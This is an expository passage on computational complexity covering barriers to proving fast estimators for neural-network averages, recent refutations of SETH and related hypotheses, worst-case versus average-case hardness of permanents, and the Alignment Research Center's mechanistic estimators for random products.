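The barrier applies to ReLU networks on bits. If a weighted sum s and a threshold θ are whole numbers, then ReLU(s − θ + 1) − ReLU(s − θ) is 1 when s ≥ θ and 0 otherwise. A threshold circuit with d layers therefore becomes a ReLU network with d hidden layers and twice as many neurons. For Gaussian inputs, one more hidden layer can turn the inputs into bits, using the steep ramps described earlier. A proof that some deterministic estimator is fast on every constant-depth network would therefore prove the lower bound for TC⁰. Two layers may be enough to meet the barrier, since Oliveira notes that nobody could rule out that polynomial-size circuits with two layers of threshold gates compute everything in NEXP.

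This makes such an estimator hard to prove correct, but gives no reason to think that it doesn't exist. Most theorists believe both that the estimator exists, because they expect that P = BPP, and that the lower bound is true. The barrier also leaves several kinds of estimator untouched:

- An algorithm that works on every network in practice, without a proof, implies nothing about NEXP.
- An algorithm that fails on some networks could fail on exactly the circuits D that the argument needs.
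- A randomized estimator doesn't lead to the contradiction, because the machine in the last step may guess but has no access to reliable coin flips. Plain sampling already estimates D's acceptance probability in polynomial time, and nobody has obtained a lower bound from it.

The natural proofs barrier helps explain why the lower bounds have been open for so long. Razborov and Rudich observed that most known lower-bound proofs contain an efficient test that accepts many hard functions and rejects all easy ones. Such a test would also distinguish pseudorandom functions from random ones if the easy functions included pseudorandom ones. Cryptographers believe that TC⁰ circuits can compute pseudorandom functions that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Williams proved that any lower bound for NEXP yields an efficient test that accepts some hard function and rejects all easy ones.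 If the cryptographers are right, the test from a proof for TC⁰ can accept only a few hard functions.

The October 2026 algorithm that counts solutions of k-CNF formulas does not cross the barrier, although it counts exactly and in less than 2ⁿ time. To turn a circuit with s two-input gates into a CNF formula with the same number of solutions, one adds a variable for each gate, so the algorithm's running time grows with n + s instead of n. For large enough n, it is faster than trying every input if the circuit has at most a fixed multiple of n gates, but with n² gates its bound is worse than 2ⁿ. Fortnow, on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the same reason why the algorithm does not speed up the traveling salesman problem.

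Known lower bounds for unrestricted circuits are also only slightly more than linear. In November 2026, OpenAI proved one for element distinctness, the problem of checking that a list has no repeated entries. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) completed the computer-checked version of the proof for ordinary Boolean circuits. For a list of m entries, each 2 log₂ m bits long, the circuit needs at least on the order of N(log N)^η gates, where N is the list's total number of bits and η is an unspecified positive constant. Williams's method would give a bound larger than every polynomial, but for a problem in NEXP, a class whose problems can be much harder than checking a list.

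### What the proof of VP ≠ VNP changes

Kabanets and Impagliazzo found a related barrier in 2004 for a much narrower problem, polynomial identity testing. The input is an arithmetic circuit, which adds and multiplies integers and variables, and the question is whether it computes the zero polynomial. Evaluating the circuit at a random point answers this with high probability, as in the earlier test of whether two expressions define the same polynomial. Oliveira states their theorem as follows. If a nondeterministic algorithm can recognize the circuits that compute zero in subexponential time, meaning time 2^(n^ε) for every ε > 0, then at least one of these statements holds:

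- NEXP contains a problem that no family of polynomial-size Boolean circuits solves.
- No family of polynomial-size arithmetic circuits over the integers computes the permanent.

The November 2026 proof of VP ≠ VNP establishes the second statement. Aaronson reports that the bound holds over every field of characteristic other than 2. This includes the rationals, so the bound also covers arithmetic circuits over the integers, which are circuits over the rationals too. At least one of the two statements is therefore true whether or not anyone finds a fast deterministic identity test. Before November, finding such a test would have proved a major new lower bound. Now, applying the theorem to such a test would prove nothing new, and in particular would not prove the first statement.

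Kabanets and Impagliazzo also proved a partial converse. If the permanent has no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits, then a deterministic algorithm can test in subexponential time whether an arithmetic formula is identically zero. (A formula is a circuit that uses each intermediate result only once.) The hypothesis is now a theorem, so such an algorithm exists. Even a fast identity test would be far from an estimator of averages, because it only has to distinguish a polynomial that is zero everywhere from one that is nonzero almost everywhere. An estimator also has to handle every probability in between.

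The barrier for CAPP is unchanged, because Williams's theorem gives only Boolean lower bounds. Fortnow writes on Computational Complexity that a Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP would be that some #P functions have no polynomial-size circuits of depth on the order of (log n)². That would imply that NEXP is not contained in TC⁰, but the algebraic proof does not extend to Boolean circuits. Fortnow illustrates the difference with satisfiability. It is NP-complete to decide whether a two-layer circuit of AND and OR gates ever outputs 1, but easy, with randomness, to decide whether an arithmetic circuit is ever nonzero.

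Experts disagree about how soon the Boolean questions will be settled. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes two more algebraic lower bounds that OpenAI proved in the same week, for matrix multiplication and for the Fourier transform, and expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long. A week later, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle that question soon. A proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself provide an estimator, because the generators that would solve CAPP require an exponential lower bound on circuit size for a problem in E.

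## How large a speed-up over sampling could exist in the worst case?

Sampling takes about 1/ε² forward passes, so each extra decimal digit of accuracy multiplies its cost by 100. A better estimator might take time

(1/ε)^c × a polynomial in the size of the network,

with an exponent c below 2. An extra digit would then cost a factor of about 32 if c = 1.5, or 10 if c = 1. Some special networks already allow this. The knapsack table for a single threshold unit has a number of entries proportional to 1/ε, so c = 1 there. The open question is whether one estimator could achieve an exponent below 2 on every network.

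Such an estimator may make random choices. A deterministic one would also solve CAPP, whatever the value of c, so proving that it works would be subject to the lower-bound barrier described earlier.

### Exponents below 1

The case against c < 1 combines standard facts about counting. A CNF formula with n variables and m clauses can be converted into a small network whose average output over random bits is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ. Multiplying an estimate with error below 2⁻ⁿ/2 by 2ⁿ and rounding gives the exact count. At this tolerance 1/ε is about 2 · 2ⁿ, so the estimator takes time 2^(cn), while trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ, both up to factors polynomial in n and m. With c = 0.9 and 100 variables, the estimator would be about a thousand times faster, ignoring polynomial factors, and the speed-up would double with every ten additional variables.

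Until October 2026, the usual reason to doubt that such an algorithm exists was the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which grew out of work by Impagliazzo and Paturi. SETH states that for every δ > 0 there is a clause width k for which no algorithm decides k-CNF satisfiability in time 2^((1−δ)n). An estimator with c < 1 would contradict SETH because it would achieve this running time for every k with the same δ.

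SETH is now known to be false. The OpenAI and Anthropic algorithms that refuted #NSETH count the satisfying assignments of k-CNF formulas in time 2^(o(n)) for each fixed k. Chukhin (2026) points out in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that these algorithms refute SETH and also the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, that deciding whether formulas with three variables per clause are satisfiable requires time 2^(δn) for some δ > 0.

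*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one form of OpenAI's algorithm with the formula "(x or y) and (y or z)", which five of the eight assignments satisfy. The clauses share y, so we cannot count the solutions of each clause separately and multiply. The algorithm replaces y in the second clause with (1 − T)y + Tz, where T is an adjustable number, and writes each clause as a polynomial that equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. Summing the product of the two polynomials over all eight assignments gives 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second clause becomes "z or z", the clauses no longer share a variable, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope there is −2, so following the line back to T = 0 gives the correct count, 5. For a large formula, the algorithm uses a few values of T at which the formula almost splits into small groups, then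 reconstructs the polynomial from its values and derivatives at those points.

The case against c < 1 can rest instead on a hypothesis proposed by Cygan and colleagues, that no algorithm decides the satisfiability of CNF formulas with clauses of any length in time 2^((1−δ)n) times a polynomial in m. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that this hypothesis is still open. In the corresponding network, a clause's length is the number of inputs its hidden neuron reads. The open hypothesis allows neurons that read every input, as in a fully connected layer, whereas SETH concerned neurons that read at most k inputs each.

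However, long clauses alone do not make counting hard. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) extends Anthropic's algorithm to circuits whose AND and OR gates take any number of inputs. For each long clause, it adds one variable s that can equal 1 only if every part of the clause is false, and it gives assignments with s = 1 a weight of −1. A true clause then contributes 1, and a false one contributes 1 − 1 = 0. The answer is the number of positive terms minus the number of negative terms, and each of these is an ordinary count. Each clause needs only a few extra variables, whatever its length, so formulas with at most a fixed multiple of n clauses also take time 2^(o(n)). The case against c < 1 therefore needs networks in which the number of neurons grows faster than the number of inputs that affect the output.

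If the hypothesis about CNF formulas also fails, a weaker one about circuits could replace it. CNF formulas are among the simplest circuits, so a fast algorithm for them would not necessarily work for deeper ones. A deep network can simulate any circuit, so an estimator with c < 1 would count the accepted inputs of every polynomial-size circuit in far less than 2ⁿ time.

Brunner and colleagues recommend basing future lower bounds on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm decides the satisfiability of CNF formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−δ)), for any δ > 0. The October algorithms are consistent with the hypothesis, but it does not rule out any positive c, because 2^(cn) exceeds 2^(n^(1−δ)) once n is large. It would rule out only much faster estimators, such as one whose running time grows like 2^(√log₂(1/ε)), more slowly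 than any positive power of 1/ε.

### Exponents between 1 and 2

The counting argument gives no information about exponents from 1 to 2. Suppose a network takes 40 bits as input, giving about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible inputs. The table compares how much computation different estimators need, ignoring constants and network size.

| Tolerance ε | Error in the count | Sampling (c = 2) | c = 1.5 | c = 1 | Trying every input |
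|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 2³⁰ | 2²⁰ | 2¹⁵ | 2¹⁰ | 2⁴⁰ |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 2²⁰ | 2⁴⁰ | 2³⁰ | 2²⁰ | 2⁴⁰ |
| 2⁻³⁰ | 2¹⁰ | 2⁶⁰ | 2⁴⁵ | 2³⁰ | 2⁴⁰ |
| 2⁻⁴¹ | 1/2 | 2⁸² | 2^61.5 | 2⁴¹ | 2⁴⁰ |

An exact count requires the tolerance in the last row. At that tolerance, even an estimator with c = 1 is no faster than trying every input, so such an estimator would not contradict any hypothesis about exact counting.

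Sampling and full enumeration take the same amount of computation at ε = 2^(−n/2), which is 2⁻²⁰ here. An estimator with c = 1.5 would be about a thousand times faster than either. But its estimate of the count could be off by about a million, which is too imprecise to distinguish a formula with one satisfying assignment from a formula with none. A fast estimator at this tolerance is therefore not known to give a fast satisfiability algorithm.

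SETH, the surviving hypothesis about CNF formulas, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis all concern exact questions, so none of them rules out a classical weight-based estimator with c between 1 and 2. A hypothesis that did would have to concern approximate answers. For example, it might state that no algorithm estimates the acceptance probability of every n-input circuit to within 2^(−n/2) in time 2^((1−δ)n), up to a polynomial in the circuit's size.

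Dell and Lapinskas showed in 2018 that, at a fixed accuracy, approximate counting can be nearly as fast as decision. If an algorithm decides the satisfiability of k-CNF formulas in time bⁿ for every k, with b between 1 and 2, then another algorithm estimates the number of satisfying assignments to within a chosen percentage in time (b + o(1))ⁿ. Stockmeyer's method does not achieve this, because each of its parity constraints involves about half the variables and cannot be written as clauses of fixed width without adding many new variables. Dell and Lapinskas's result neither lowers the exponent of 1/ε nor proves a limit on it.

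A quantum computer can reach c = 1. Amplitude estimation, a method by Brassard, Høyer, Mosca and Tapp, runs the network on a superposition of all inputs. If the network outputs 1 with probability p, the resulting state is at an angle θ from the subspace where the output is 0, with sin²θ = p. A fixed operation, which runs the network once forward and once in reverse, rotates the state by 2θ. Because the total angle grows in proportion to the number of rotations, N rotations determine θ to within about 1/N, while N independent samples give an error of about 1/√N. Estimating a one-in-a-trillion probability to within 10 percent takes tens of millions of rotations, compared with 10¹⁴ samples.

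Nayak and Wu proved in 1999 that no quantum black-box estimator can have an exponent below 1, but a quantum estimator that reads the weights might. *Uniform Quantum Average-Case Fine-Grained Hardness of Arithmetized k-Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) states a quantum version of SETH with 2^(n/2) in place of 2ⁿ, because quantum search can find a satisfying assignment in about 2^(n/2) steps. By the counting argument, that hypothesis would have ruled out only c < 1/2. The October algorithms refute the quantum hypothesis too, because a quantum computer can run classical algorithms.

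### Savings in the size of the network

The counting argument allows the running time to include any polynomial in the network's size, so it doesn't limit savings in that polynomial. Even plain sampling can save time by running many inputs at once. If n inputs are stacked as the columns of a matrix, applying a fully connected layer of width n to them means multiplying two n × n matrices. The textbook method takes n³ multiplications, or n² per input.

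Strassen's method multiplies two matrices, each divided into four blocks, with seven block products instead of eight. Applied repeatedly at width 256, it takes 7⁸ multiplications (about 5.8 million) instead of 16.8 million, which is 2.9 times fewer, but it needs more additions. Asymptotically faster methods take time close to n^ω, and *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives ω < 2.372 as the known bound in October 2026. With these methods, sampling takes about n^1.372/ε² steps instead of n²/ε² when the tolerance is small enough to fill the batches. The product has n² entries, so ω cannot be below 2, and batching can speed up sampling by at most a factor of about n. Batching does not change the number of forward passes, 1/ε², so c is still 2.

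The factor of n that weight-based estimators gain over sampling on wide random MLPs also comes from a better dependence on network size. Wu and colleagues assume textbook matrix multiplication for all the algorithms they compare. A running time of n/ε² would be faster than sampling with fast multiplication by a factor of only n^0.372. If ω were 2, this advantage would disappear, up to factors smaller than any power of n, unless fast multiplication also sped up the weight-based algorithm.

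Such a saving can look like a smaller exponent when ε depends on the width. At ε = 1/n, a time of n/ε² equals n² · (1/ε), as if c were 1. At ε = n⁻¹⁰, the same time equals n² · (1/ε)^1.9, as if c were 1.9. A real improvement in the exponent would persist as ε shrinks for a fixed network.

### The refutations of 3SUM and shortest paths

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook algorithm takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the distance between every pair of points in a graph with n points, and its textbook algorithm takes about n³ steps. Many researchers had conjectured that no algorithm could reduce either exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams reduced them to 1.9992 and 2.9995, with an algorithm that an Anthropic AI model discovered. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM algorithm is at least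 twice as fast as the old one only when n is at least 2¹²⁵⁰.

Both results come from a faster way to compute selected entries of a matrix product. The task is to compute N²/√D chosen entries of the product of an N × D matrix and a D × N matrix, where D is at most N^(1/18). Computing these entries one at a time takes N²√D steps, and computing the whole product takes slightly more than N². The new algorithm takes N²/D^0.063. It modifies an existing fast multiplication method to skip the steps that affect only unwanted entries. Researchers had already reduced 3SUM and shortest paths to problems of this kind, as evidence that such matrix problems were hard. With the new algorithm, the same reductions give faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths.

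*3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gives a different algorithm for 3SUM that also beats n² by a fixed power, so the speed-up does not depend on one technique. The paper also refutes the corresponding hypothesis for sums of any fixed odd number of terms.

None of this refuted SETH. *Hardness for Triangle Problems* (2022) reports no known direct relationship between SETH and the other two hypotheses, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that their method does not speed up CNF satisfiability. Unrelated algorithms refuted SETH three weeks later, and in November *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted another conjecture of this type. Decades without a better algorithm turned out to be weak evidence that none existed. This is a reason to be less confident in the surviving hypothesis about CNF formulas, although no known algorithm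 contradicts it.

Orthogonal Vectors, a problem closely related to that hypothesis, is also still conjectured to be hard. It asks whether two lists of N vectors of zeros and ones contain a pair, one from each list, with no position where both have a 1. To express a CNF formula this way, we again split its n variables into two halves. Each of the N = 2^(n/2) assignments to a half becomes a vector with a 1 for every clause it leaves unsatisfied, so a pair with no 1 in common gives a satisfying assignment. An algorithm that took time N^(2−δ) for some constant δ > 0, up to a factor polynomial in the length of the vectors, would therefore refute the hypothesis about CNF formulas.

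Chukhin proved that any fixed-depth circuit made only of AND, OR and NOT gates needs at least about N² gates when the vector length is polynomially related to N.

The bound already holds when the length is a large enough fixed power of log N. But such circuits need exponentially many gates just to compute parity, so the theorem does not cover algorithms based on matrix multiplication, the technique behind the first 3SUM and shortest-paths improvements.

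Improvements as small as those for 3SUM would matter little for estimators in practice. An exponent of 1.999 would be consistent with both the black-box bounds and the hypotheses above, but at ε = 0.001 it would reduce computation by less than 1 percent.

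## Does hardness in the worst case carry over to random instances?

A worst-case hardness theorem shows that every fast algorithm fails on some input, but not how many inputs it fails on. For example, a problem could have strings of 200 bits as its inputs. If the first 100 bits are all 0, the other 100 encode a formula, and the question is whether the formula is satisfiable. Otherwise the answer is "no". The general version, in which the prefix is half of the string, is NP-complete, because adding a prefix of zeros turns any formula into an input. Yet an algorithm that always answers "no" is wrong on at most one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the 200-bit strings.

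Whether random instances are hard depends on the problem and the distribution. Worst-case hardness carries over to random instances for computing the permanent exactly. Nobody has proved a similar link for NP-complete problems. Some random counting problems have estimators that do about as well as sampling without drawing any samples.

### Average-case guarantees

An average-case problem consists of a question and a probability distribution over its inputs. Watson (2010), in *Relativized Worlds Without Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP*, gives the two standard definitions of solving one. A heuristic algorithm receives an input and a failure rate δ, runs in time polynomial in the input length and 1/δ, and gives a wrong answer with probability at most δ. An errorless algorithm is never wrong but may answer "don't know" with probability at most δ. In the example above, a heuristic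 algorithm can always answer "no" unless δ is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, in which case it has time to try every assignment. It becomes errorless if it answers "don't know" instead of guessing "no" when the prefix is all zeros.

For numerical estimates, the usual guarantee limits the squared error averaged over random instances. If the root-mean-square error over random networks is 0.01, at most 1 percent of the networks have an error above 0.1. The guarantee does not cover networks drawn from a different distribution.

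### The permanent of a random matrix

The permanent of an n × n matrix is the sum of n! products, each with one entry from every row and every column. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. The determinant sums the same products but with a minus sign on half of them, which makes it easy to compute. Computing the permanent exactly is #P-hard.

In 1991, Lipton showed that an algorithm that computes the permanent of most matrices over a finite field can be turned into one that works for all of them. Suppose we want the permanent of the matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), which is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Working modulo 11, we choose a random matrix R, say with rows (2, 5) and (7, 3), and run the algorithm on A + tR for t = 1, 2 and 3.

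| t | Rows of A + tR, modulo 11 | Permanent, modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 7), (10, 7) | 3 |
| 2 | (5, 1), (6, 10) | 1 |
| 3 | (7, 6), (2, 2) | 4 |

Each product in the permanent contains two entries, so the permanent of A + tR is a polynomial q(t) of degree 2. Three values determine it, and its value at t = 0 is the permanent of A:

q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3) = 9 − 3 + 4 = 10.

The algorithm never has to run on A itself. Because R is uniformly random, so is tR for every nonzero t, and adding the fixed matrix A to tR leaves it uniformly random. Each of the three matrices on its own is therefore uniformly random, however unusual A is.

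An n × n matrix requires n + 1 points. If the algorithm is wrong on at most a fraction 1/(3(n + 1)) of matrices, all n + 1 answers are correct with probability at least 2/3, and repeating the procedure with new choices of R makes failure unlikely. For n = 100, the algorithm may fail on one matrix in 303. Later proofs require the algorithm to be right on only some fixed inverse-polynomial fraction of matrices. When the permanent is larger than the modulus, one can repeat the calculation with several primes and combine the remainders.

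*Unstructured Hardness to Average-Case Randomness* (Chen, Rothblum and Tell, 2022) defines a function as randomly self-reducible if one can quickly compute it on any input from its values on random inputs of the same length. The paper also proves that if some problem solvable in linear memory takes exponential time in the worst case, then some problem in the same class is so hard on average that no algorithm below a certain exponential running time can answer noticeably more than half of the inputs correctly.

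Lipton's argument applies only to functions that are low-degree polynomials in the entries of their input. The average output of a ReLU network is not a polynomial in the weights. For a single neuron with weight vector w and Gaussian inputs, it is the length of w divided by √(2π), and the length involves a square root. The argument therefore gives no direct evidence that the average output is hard to estimate for networks with random weights.

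### Permanents with some error allowed

Lipton's reduction also requires exact answers. With real numbers, the formula 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3) can magnify an error in the three values by a factor of 7. For a 100 × 100 matrix, the corresponding factor is 2¹⁰¹ − 1, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. If the random matrix is Gaussian, adding A also shifts its mean, so the result is no longer a typical instance. To keep the shift small, the reduction can add only a tiny multiple of A and must then extrapolate much further, which magnifies the errors even more.

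How hard it is to approximate a permanent depends on whether its terms can cancel. *Subexponential Approximation of the Permanent in Deterministic Polynomial Time* (2026) cites a randomized polynomial-time algorithm by Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda that estimates the permanent of any matrix with nonnegative entries to within any chosen percentage. But for arbitrary complex matrices, even a relative approximation is #P-hard (Mann 2026, *Fast Algorithms for Permanents of Permutationally-Dominant Matrices*).

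Aaronson and Arkhipov conjectured that approximating the permanent stays hard for random complex matrices. In the version that *Pal's permanent conjecture* (2026) gives, the entries are independent complex Gaussians with mean 0, and the conjecture is that estimating the permanent to within a relative error ε with probability at least 1 − δ is #P-hard. Aaronson and Arkhipov needed this conjecture for boson sampling, an experiment that sends photons through a random network of optical components. The probability of each outcome is proportional to the squared size of a permanent. The conjecture would help show that no ordinary computer can efficiently simulate the experiment, even approximately, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

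A second version of the conjecture allows an additive error in the squared permanent of ε times its average value, which is n! when the entries have variance 1 (*Proof of the hiding conjecture for Gaussian boson sampling*, 2026). The two versions are equivalent only if permanents are rarely much smaller than √(n!). Otherwise, an error that is small compared with the average could be large compared with the squared permanent itself. Aaronson and Arkhipov also conjectured that permanents are rarely this small, which Aaronson describes in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* as the claim that the permanent isn't "absurdly" concentrated around 0.

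Koehler and Leung proved that claim in *Anticoncentration of the Permanent in Ginibre Ensembles* (July 2026). The probability that the permanent's absolute value is below ε√(n!) is at most a constant times nε². Their proof shows that the permanent is, in a precise sense, less concentrated near 0 than the determinant, whose squared absolute value has the same distribution as a product of independent random variables with a known formula.

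The hardness conjecture is still open, though proofs now come closer to the error it allows. The typical probability of an outcome in boson sampling is about e^(−n log n − n), and the conjecture allows an error of that probability divided by a polynomial in n. *Exponential improvements to the average-case hardness of BosonSampling* (Bouland, Datta and colleagues, 2024) proved #P-hardness for a smaller error, the typical probability divided by e^(O(n^γ)), for any constant γ > 0. The proof of VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle the conjecture, because the lower bound that Aaronson reports is for algebraic circuits that compute every permanent exactly.

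The conjecture also depends on the mean being 0. Mann cites polynomial-time algorithms that give relative approximations for random matrices whose entries have a small nonzero mean, even one that shrinks polynomially as n grows. A nonzero mean gives all n! products a common part, and these parts add up instead of canceling. For n = 100, a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1, they add up to about 10¹²⁸, while the size of a permanent with mean-zero entries is typically about 10⁷⁹.

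### Why no such link is known for NP

Nobody knows how to turn the worst-case hardness of an NP-complete problem into average-case hardness. Even if someone proved that P ≠ NP, every NP problem could still be easy on average for every distribution that an efficient algorithm can sample from.

Lipton's reduction is nonadaptive, meaning that it chooses all its random matrices before it sees any answers. Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that no nonadaptive reduction can show that worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness for NP unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The idea, which goes back to Feigenbaum and Fortnow, is that such a reduction would provide short proofs that formulas are unsatisfiable. A verifier runs the reduction many times to generate random questions, and a prover supplies a certificate for each one whose answer is "yes". The prover can cheat only by withholding certificates,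 and a verifier that is told in advance what fraction of random questions have the answer "yes" can detect when too many are missing. Most theorists doubt that all unsatisfiable formulas have short proofs of this kind.

An adaptive reduction, which chooses later questions after seeing earlier answers, might still work, but other results limit the methods that could prove it correct. Many arguments in complexity theory are relativizing, meaning they remain valid if every algorithm can call the same extra subroutine, or oracle. Impagliazzo and Rudich constructed an oracle under which NP is hard in the worst case but easy for heuristic algorithms, so no relativizing argument can rule out this combination.

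Watson found a barrier even to proving that NP is hard for errorless algorithms, which might be easier because these algorithms must meet a stricter standard. He constructed an oracle relative to which no reduction, adaptive or not, can use an errorless average-case algorithm for NP to solve every NP problem in the worst case. His result applies only to reductions that run the average-case algorithm without reading its code.

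The best positive result is Hirahara's 2021 proof that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, then every such problem has a worst-case algorithm that takes time 2^(O(n/log n)). Ignoring constants, that is 2¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of 1,000 bits, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for exhaustive search, but it is still far from polynomial.

In October 2026, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues proved in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* that improving this bound to polynomial time is equivalent to proving that if one task about short programs has an efficient algorithm, so does a second. The first task is to distinguish strings that some short program prints within time t from strings that no short program prints even in time polynomial in t. The second task is the same, except that the latter time limit is only t plus a polynomial in the string's length. They also showed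 that any efficient reduction between the two tasks must use nonrelativizing techniques.

### Estimating random products

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied random versions of several #P-hard counting problems. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* treats them all as averages of a product,

M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) · F(c₂, x) · … · F(c_k, x).

The estimator receives the random parameters c₁, …, c_k and has to estimate the average of M over random x. ARC measures its squared error on average over the parameters. The three main cases are:

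| Problem | Parameter cᵢ | Input x | Factor F(cᵢ, x) | What the average gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces | Gaussian vector | Gaussian vector | 1 if cᵢ · x ≥ 0, otherwise 0 | Probability that all k neurons in a random ReLU layer are active |
| #3-SAT | Random three-variable clause | Random bits | 1 if x satisfies the clause, otherwise 0 | Fraction of satisfying assignments |
| {0,1}-permanent, with k = n | Row of n random bits | Random permutation | Entry of row i in column x(i) | Permanent divided by n! |

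Multiplying out the whole product would produce exponentially many terms, so ARC's estimator multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step. ARC calls these two operations deduction and projection.

Two random halfspaces in 100 dimensions show how this works. Let a and b be the dot products of x with two unit vectors, so that a and b are standard Gaussians with some correlation ρ. The first factor is 1 when a ≥ 0. Its best approximation by a polynomial of degree 1 is

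1/2 + a/√(2π).

The estimator replaces the first factor with this polynomial, multiplies by the second factor and takes the exact average, which is 1/4 + ρ/(2π). The true probability is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a correlation of about 0.1 in absolute value. For ρ = 0.1, the estimate is 0.26592 and the true value is 0.26594. Treating the halfspaces as independent would give 0.25, and an estimate from 100 random samples would have a typical error of 0.044.

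The simplification works because the terms that the first projection discards, which have degree 3 and higher, have only a small effect on the answer, proportional to ρ³ or smaller. An adversary could instead choose two identical halfspaces, with ρ = 1, and the estimate would then be 0.41, although the true probability is 0.5.

With more factors, the procedure is:

1. **Multiply in the next factor.** The estimator has a simplified function g that stands for the product so far, and it multiplies g by the next factor.
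2. **Find what the remaining factors can detect.** Let f be the product of the factors still to come. The distribution of f determines a kernel, K(x, x′) = E[f(x) f(x′)], where the average is over random f. Each eigenfunction of K is a possible component of g, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly a typical f responds to it.
3. **Project.** The estimator keeps the components with the largest eigenvalues and drops the rest. The mean squared error from this step is at most the largest dropped eigenvalue times the average of g².
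4. **Repeat.** After the last factor, the estimator returns the average of the resulting function.

Symmetry limits how large the eigenvalues can be. Random halfspaces have no preferred direction, so all components of the same degree have the same eigenvalue. In 100 dimensions, there are 171,600 independent components of degree 3. The eigenvalues of all components add up to the average of f², which is at most 1, so each degree-3 component has an eigenvalue of at most 1/171,600. Higher degrees have more components, so the bound on their eigenvalues is smaller.

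The Alignment Research Center (ARC) keeps polynomials of degree up to d, the largest integer for which nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². With n = 100 and as much computation as 10,000 samples would take, d is 2, and each polynomial has 5,151 coefficients. The intersection of ten random halfspaces contains 1/1,024 of inputs on average. The bound above, adjusted for the shrinking averages of f² and g², limits the typical error of each projection to 0.000075. The errors from nine projections add up to at most 0.0007, compared with a typical error of 0.0003 for 10,000 samples. The difficult part was making each step fast enough, which ARC did by writing the polynomials in the Hermite basis, whose members are uncorrelated for Gaussian inputs.

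For #3-SAT, the components are products of variables, each equal to 1 if true and −1 if false. The clause "x or y or z" equals 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z)/8, and negating a variable flips its sign. Multiplying by a clause therefore turns each component into at most eight components, and the projection drops those that involve too many variables. ARC has a second algorithm for #3-SAT, based on simulated random walks, that needs less randomness in the problem. Each factor's coefficients can be any size, as long as there are few of them and their signs are random.

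For halfspaces and #3-SAT, ARC's estimators match or outperform sampling, up to logarithmic factors. They do less well on {0,1}-permanents. The functions in that problem are defined on permutations, and their symmetry doesn't fit the general framework ARC uses for the other two problems. The n! products summed in the permanent are also correlated, because every entry has a positive mean.

If the entries are 1 or −1 with equal probability, it is easy to match the accuracy of sampling. Any two different products in the permanent's sum are uncorrelated, since each contains a random sign that the other lacks. The permanent then has mean 0 and a typical size of √(n!), which is about 1.6 × 10⁹ for n = 20. Averaging 10,000 randomly chosen products and multiplying by 20! gives a typical error of 2.4 × 10¹⁶, about 15 million times the typical error from always answering 0.

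These results depend on the distribution. When it first described the method, the Alignment Research Center reported no general solution for halfspaces whose vectors come from a Gaussian distribution with an arbitrary covariance matrix. It also listed halfspaces chosen by a learning algorithm as an unsolved case.

### Why these estimators do not contradict #P-hardness

The #P-hardness results concern exact counts or, for some problems, relative error. ARC's estimators aim only for the additive accuracy that sampling already achieves in polynomial time on every instance. Their contribution is to reach about the same accuracy by deduction, on average over random instances.

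For random 3-SAT with 100 variables and 420 clauses, close to the density at which random formulas are hardest to solve, an assignment satisfies a random formula with probability (7/8)⁴²⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁵. A Monte Carlo estimate from 10,000 samples has a root-mean-square error of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. An estimator that always answers 0 has a far smaller error, yet it doesn't determine whether any formula is satisfiable. Matching the error of 10,000 samples is demanding only for formulas with up to about 69 clauses, for which at least one of the samples is satisfying on average.

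The Gaussian permanent conjecture also concerns errors much smaller than those of Monte Carlo sampling. Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variance 1 give the same typical sizes as random signs. For n = 20, an estimator with an error of about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ matches 10,000 samples, while the conjecture concerns errors much smaller than 1.6 × 10⁹.

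## How do weight-based estimators beat sampling on wide random networks?

Wu and colleagues' algorithm beats sampling on wide random MLPs, whereas the best known mechanistic estimators for random products roughly match it. The algorithm uses the input distribution and the weights to calculate an approximate distribution for each layer in turn, up to the output, without running the network. When the tolerance is small enough, it is faster than sampling by a factor of at least a constant times n, where n is the network's width.

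The inputs are standard Gaussians, and each weight is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n. (ReLU halves the mean square of a Gaussian centered at 0, and the factor of 2 makes up for this, so signals stay about the same size from layer to layer.)

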